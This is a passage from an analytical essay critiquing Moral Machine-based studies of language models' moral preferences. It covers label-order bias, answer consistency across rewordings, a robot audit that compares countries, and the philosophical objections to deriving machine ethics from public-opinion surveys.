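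Language models often do favour one label. When Oh and Demberg renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always picked "(B)" if it gave a valid answer at all, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. With the original labels, however, Llama 2 chose "Case 1" only 53% of the time. If that habit had nothing to do with the content of the dilemmas, the imbalance would create effects of only about 0.03:

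**(0.53 − 0.47) × 0.50 = 0.03**

The flaw therefore probably explains little of what Takemoto reported for Llama 2, unless the model's habit varied between types of dilemma. It could explain more of the GPT-4 results. With balanced dilemmas, GPT-4 chose "Case 2" about 59% of the time and "Case 1" about 33%, and gave no valid answer in the rest. The same tendency to choose "Case 2" in the unbalanced set would create effects of about 0.14, larger than the human AMCE for gender.

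PaLM 2's results are even more suspicious, although Oh and Demberg did not test that model. Takemoto found that it saved humans, women, less fit people, people of low status and the smaller group. Choosing "Case 2" favoured exactly these sides. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain its choices, it often answered that fewer people would die, even when both groups were the same size. A tendency to answer "Case 2" would explain both the unusual preferences and the poor explanations.

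Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and ran them on more models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model that Takemoto had not tested, chose "Case 2" at least 95% of the time, and most of their effects were close to zero. In an unbalanced test, this habit would have looked like firm moral views. The stronger models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model, still showed several consistent preferences, though many differed from those Takemoto had reported.

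Oh and Demberg also wrote each dilemma in 16 ways that should not have changed the answer, for example by swapping the options or changing the punctuation. The largest Llama model gave the same answer to all 16 versions of only 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the smaller ones did so for fewer than 2%. They concluded that the models could not reason about moral dilemmas, and contrasted them with people, whose values should not shift with small changes in wording.

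This contrast overstates how much more consistent people are than models. The largest Llama model changed 19% of its answers when the options swapped places, while the Americans in the political surveys by Clayton and colleagues changed about 23% when they saw a question again with left and right reversed. Giving the same answer 16 times is also a demanding standard. Someone with an independent 20% chance of departing from their first answer in each of the other 15 versions would give the same answer every time only about 4% of the time. But the smaller models were clearly less consistent than people. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model changed 78% of its answers when the options swapped places, which means it was mostly choosing by label.

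These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The problem with the method will also affect tests of newer models if researchers reuse the old generator. The persona study followed Takemoto's procedure and may have the same imbalance. The imbalance alone would not explain the gap between GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive, because both personas judged the same dilemmas.

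### National scores in a robot audit

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* moves the comparison from cars to robots that must decide whom to help first. In one scenario, a hotel robot can evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. In another, a robot can offer a therapy session to a chief executive or a homeless patient. The researchers put nine such scenarios to four language models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and collected 57,600 decisions. They then checked whether the United States, China, Japan and Mexico fell in the same order on each model's answers as on the Moral Machine's scores.

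Those scores come from the project's results website, which rescales each preference so that 0 is the weakest of any country and 1 the strongest. Japan's 0.00 for saving more lives therefore means that its preference was the weakest, not that it had none. Its AMCE of 0.374 still shows a clear preference, and Japanese visitors spared the larger group in about 69% of the relevant dilemmas. The audit's researchers explain this, and stress that all four countries lean the same way on all three attributes they tested. They make a smaller mistake when they call a score of 0.50 the median country. That score is the midpoint between the two most extreme countries, and most countries could fall on one side of it.

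Because the extremes set the scale, a few unusual places can change every place's score. The two highest AMCEs for age are for Guernsey and Réunion, which the website apparently leaves out. Including them would have shifted the scores of the four audited countries by up to 0.12. Small samples are the most likely to produce extreme values by chance, so the scale's endpoints may be among its least reliable values.

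Rescaling also makes small differences look large. Mexico scores 0.68 for age and the United States 0.63. On the website's scale, the highest AMCE is 0.585 and the lowest is above zero, so the two countries differ by at most about 0.03, or 1.5 percentage points in visitors' choices. The audit's main measure counts only whether a model puts two countries in the right order. It penalizes a model as much for reversing Mexico and the United States as for reversing the United States and China, whose scores are more than ten times as far apart.

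On this measure, 1 means a model always orders the countries as the Moral Machine does, and −1 means it always reverses that order. The four models together scored 0.09. Mistral Large did best with 0.32, and DeepSeek R1 was slightly below zero. Telling the models which country they were in did not help overall. Scores rose to 0.32 when the prompts also included examples of local attitudes, but the researchers had chosen them to match the Moral Machine's results, so the prompts already contained part of the answer.

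The models often gave the same answers for all four countries, especially when one group was larger. The audit classifies this as a failure to reflect cultural differences. But if most people in every country would help the larger group, a robot that always does so agrees with the majority everywhere. It fails only if a robot in Japan should help the smaller group more often than a robot in America because a larger minority of Japanese visitors did. The researchers don't claim that robots should follow such a rule. They present the scores as a description of populations rather than a target, but a company that used the audit to approve products would be treating them as a target.

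The audit also repeats the design flaw in Takemoto's dilemmas in a more extreme form. The larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status were always option A. To check for a bias towards the first option, the researchers subtracted 5 or 10 percentage points from every result, which hardly changed the findings. But subtracting the same amount everywhere can't reveal a bias that differs between languages, which would distort a comparison of countries. The researchers list fully balancing the options as future work.

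### Why public opinion does not settle what is right

A more basic objection applies however well preferences are measured. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue that designers who derive a machine's ethics from surveys commit the naturalistic fallacy by inferring what ought to be done from facts alone. The fact that most people would save the woman does not by itself imply anything about whether a car should. The argument needs another premise, such as "machines should do what most people prefer". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject that premise because majorities have at times supported slavery and racism.

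In discussing the Moral Machine, the three philosophers focus on its omission of race and ethnicity. If a society values the lives of an ethnic minority less, a faithful survey would record this, and a car that followed the survey would act on it. The designers avoided this problem by not varying those traits, but that was their own ethical decision and did not come from a survey. The philosophers conclude that the result is neither an accurate picture of a culture's values nor a sound ethical rule. They also point out that Noothigattu and colleagues described their system's decisions as "credible", a more modest word than "ethical".

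Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair cite the philosopher John Harris as another critic in the debate over asking laypeople about life-and-death decisions. Surveys can still be useful despite these objections. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker want ethical principles to determine which facts matter, and researchers to then find out those facts. For instance, a principle of respect for autonomy might forbid exposing passengers to a risk they have not accepted, and a survey could find out whether they have accepted it.

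Rule 9 of the German ethics code starts from a principle. It bans distinctions by personal features and forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rule doesn't depend on how many Germans agree with it, just as a ban on discrimination in hiring doesn't depend on how many employers would like to discriminate.

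A benchmark based on the Moral Machine would penalise a model that followed this rule. A model that matched visitors exactly on five attributes but ignored age, gender, fitness and status would have a distance of about 0.63 from the human effects, roughly three quarters of GPT-4o's distance in the persona study. Takemoto warned that the models' strong preference for saving women went against the German guidelines and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, yet his distance measure would have rewarded a mild preference for saving them.

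Awad and colleagues replied to this kind of objection in advance. They argue in their *Nature* article that policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of national differences in moral preferences, since the public may reject cars that follow rules it finds offensive. This avoids the naturalistic fallacy as long as the conclusion is only that officials should expect resistance and explain themselves. An official who weakened Rule 9 because of the data would also have to argue that public resistance justifies permitting discrimination.

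Even an official who only wants to anticipate resistance to a rule like Germany's would learn more from the surveys that offered equal treatment as an option than from the site's dilemmas.

### Asking what people would accept

Some of these problems come from the Moral Machine's design and are avoidable. Members of the team behind the voting system later applied the same general approach to food donations in Pittsburgh, for a nonprofit called 412 Food Rescue. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the voters as a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who decided which of several hundred organisations should receive a delivery. Many compared up to 100 pairs, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. This approach largely solves the problem of too few answers per person. It also replaces anonymous volunteers with people who know the work and are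 affected by the results. Someone must still decide who counts as affected and how many voters each group gets.

More recently, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) changed the question as well, asking in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* which options a society should permit at all. Developers face this question too when they decide which answers a chatbot may give. In the paper's model, each voter reports how much they like each option and which options they find acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it imposes too much on a minority, or because a clearly better option is available.

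Their rule for protecting minorities gives each group blocking power in proportion to its size. For example, 30% of voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than 70% of the other possibilities to it. One variant makes it harder to block options that many other voters accept. Under averaging, a minority of 30% may lose almost every dispute, but this rule always lets it block the outcomes it finds worst.

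Dong and colleagues tested their methods on five datasets from areas such as political elections, AI ethics and moral dilemmas. Methods that fail one of the three principles in theory also violated it in these datasets.

Asking people separately what they find acceptable would fill one of the largest gaps in the Moral Machine data. Someone who would save a woman if forced to choose, but who objects to cars that take gender into account, could then report both views. The existing dataset doesn't include the objection, so researchers who use it to study acceptability have to rely on visitors' choices to infer what they would have accepted.

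Who the rule protects also depends on who counts as a voter. If each country counts as one voter, to simplify the Moral Machine's data, the rule protects minorities of countries. A group that makes up 30% of the population in every country would have no blocking power, because the majority would decide each country's vote.

Other recent work fixes different parts of the problem. Choi and colleagues added compromises to their dilemmas, which avoids the forced choice, and Flanigan and Si's result supports asking people about a rule directly. Neither approach makes a sample representative or shows whether people would give the same answer next week. The 2026 robot audit uses new scenarios but still takes its national norms from volunteers who judged car accidents in 2016 and 2017.
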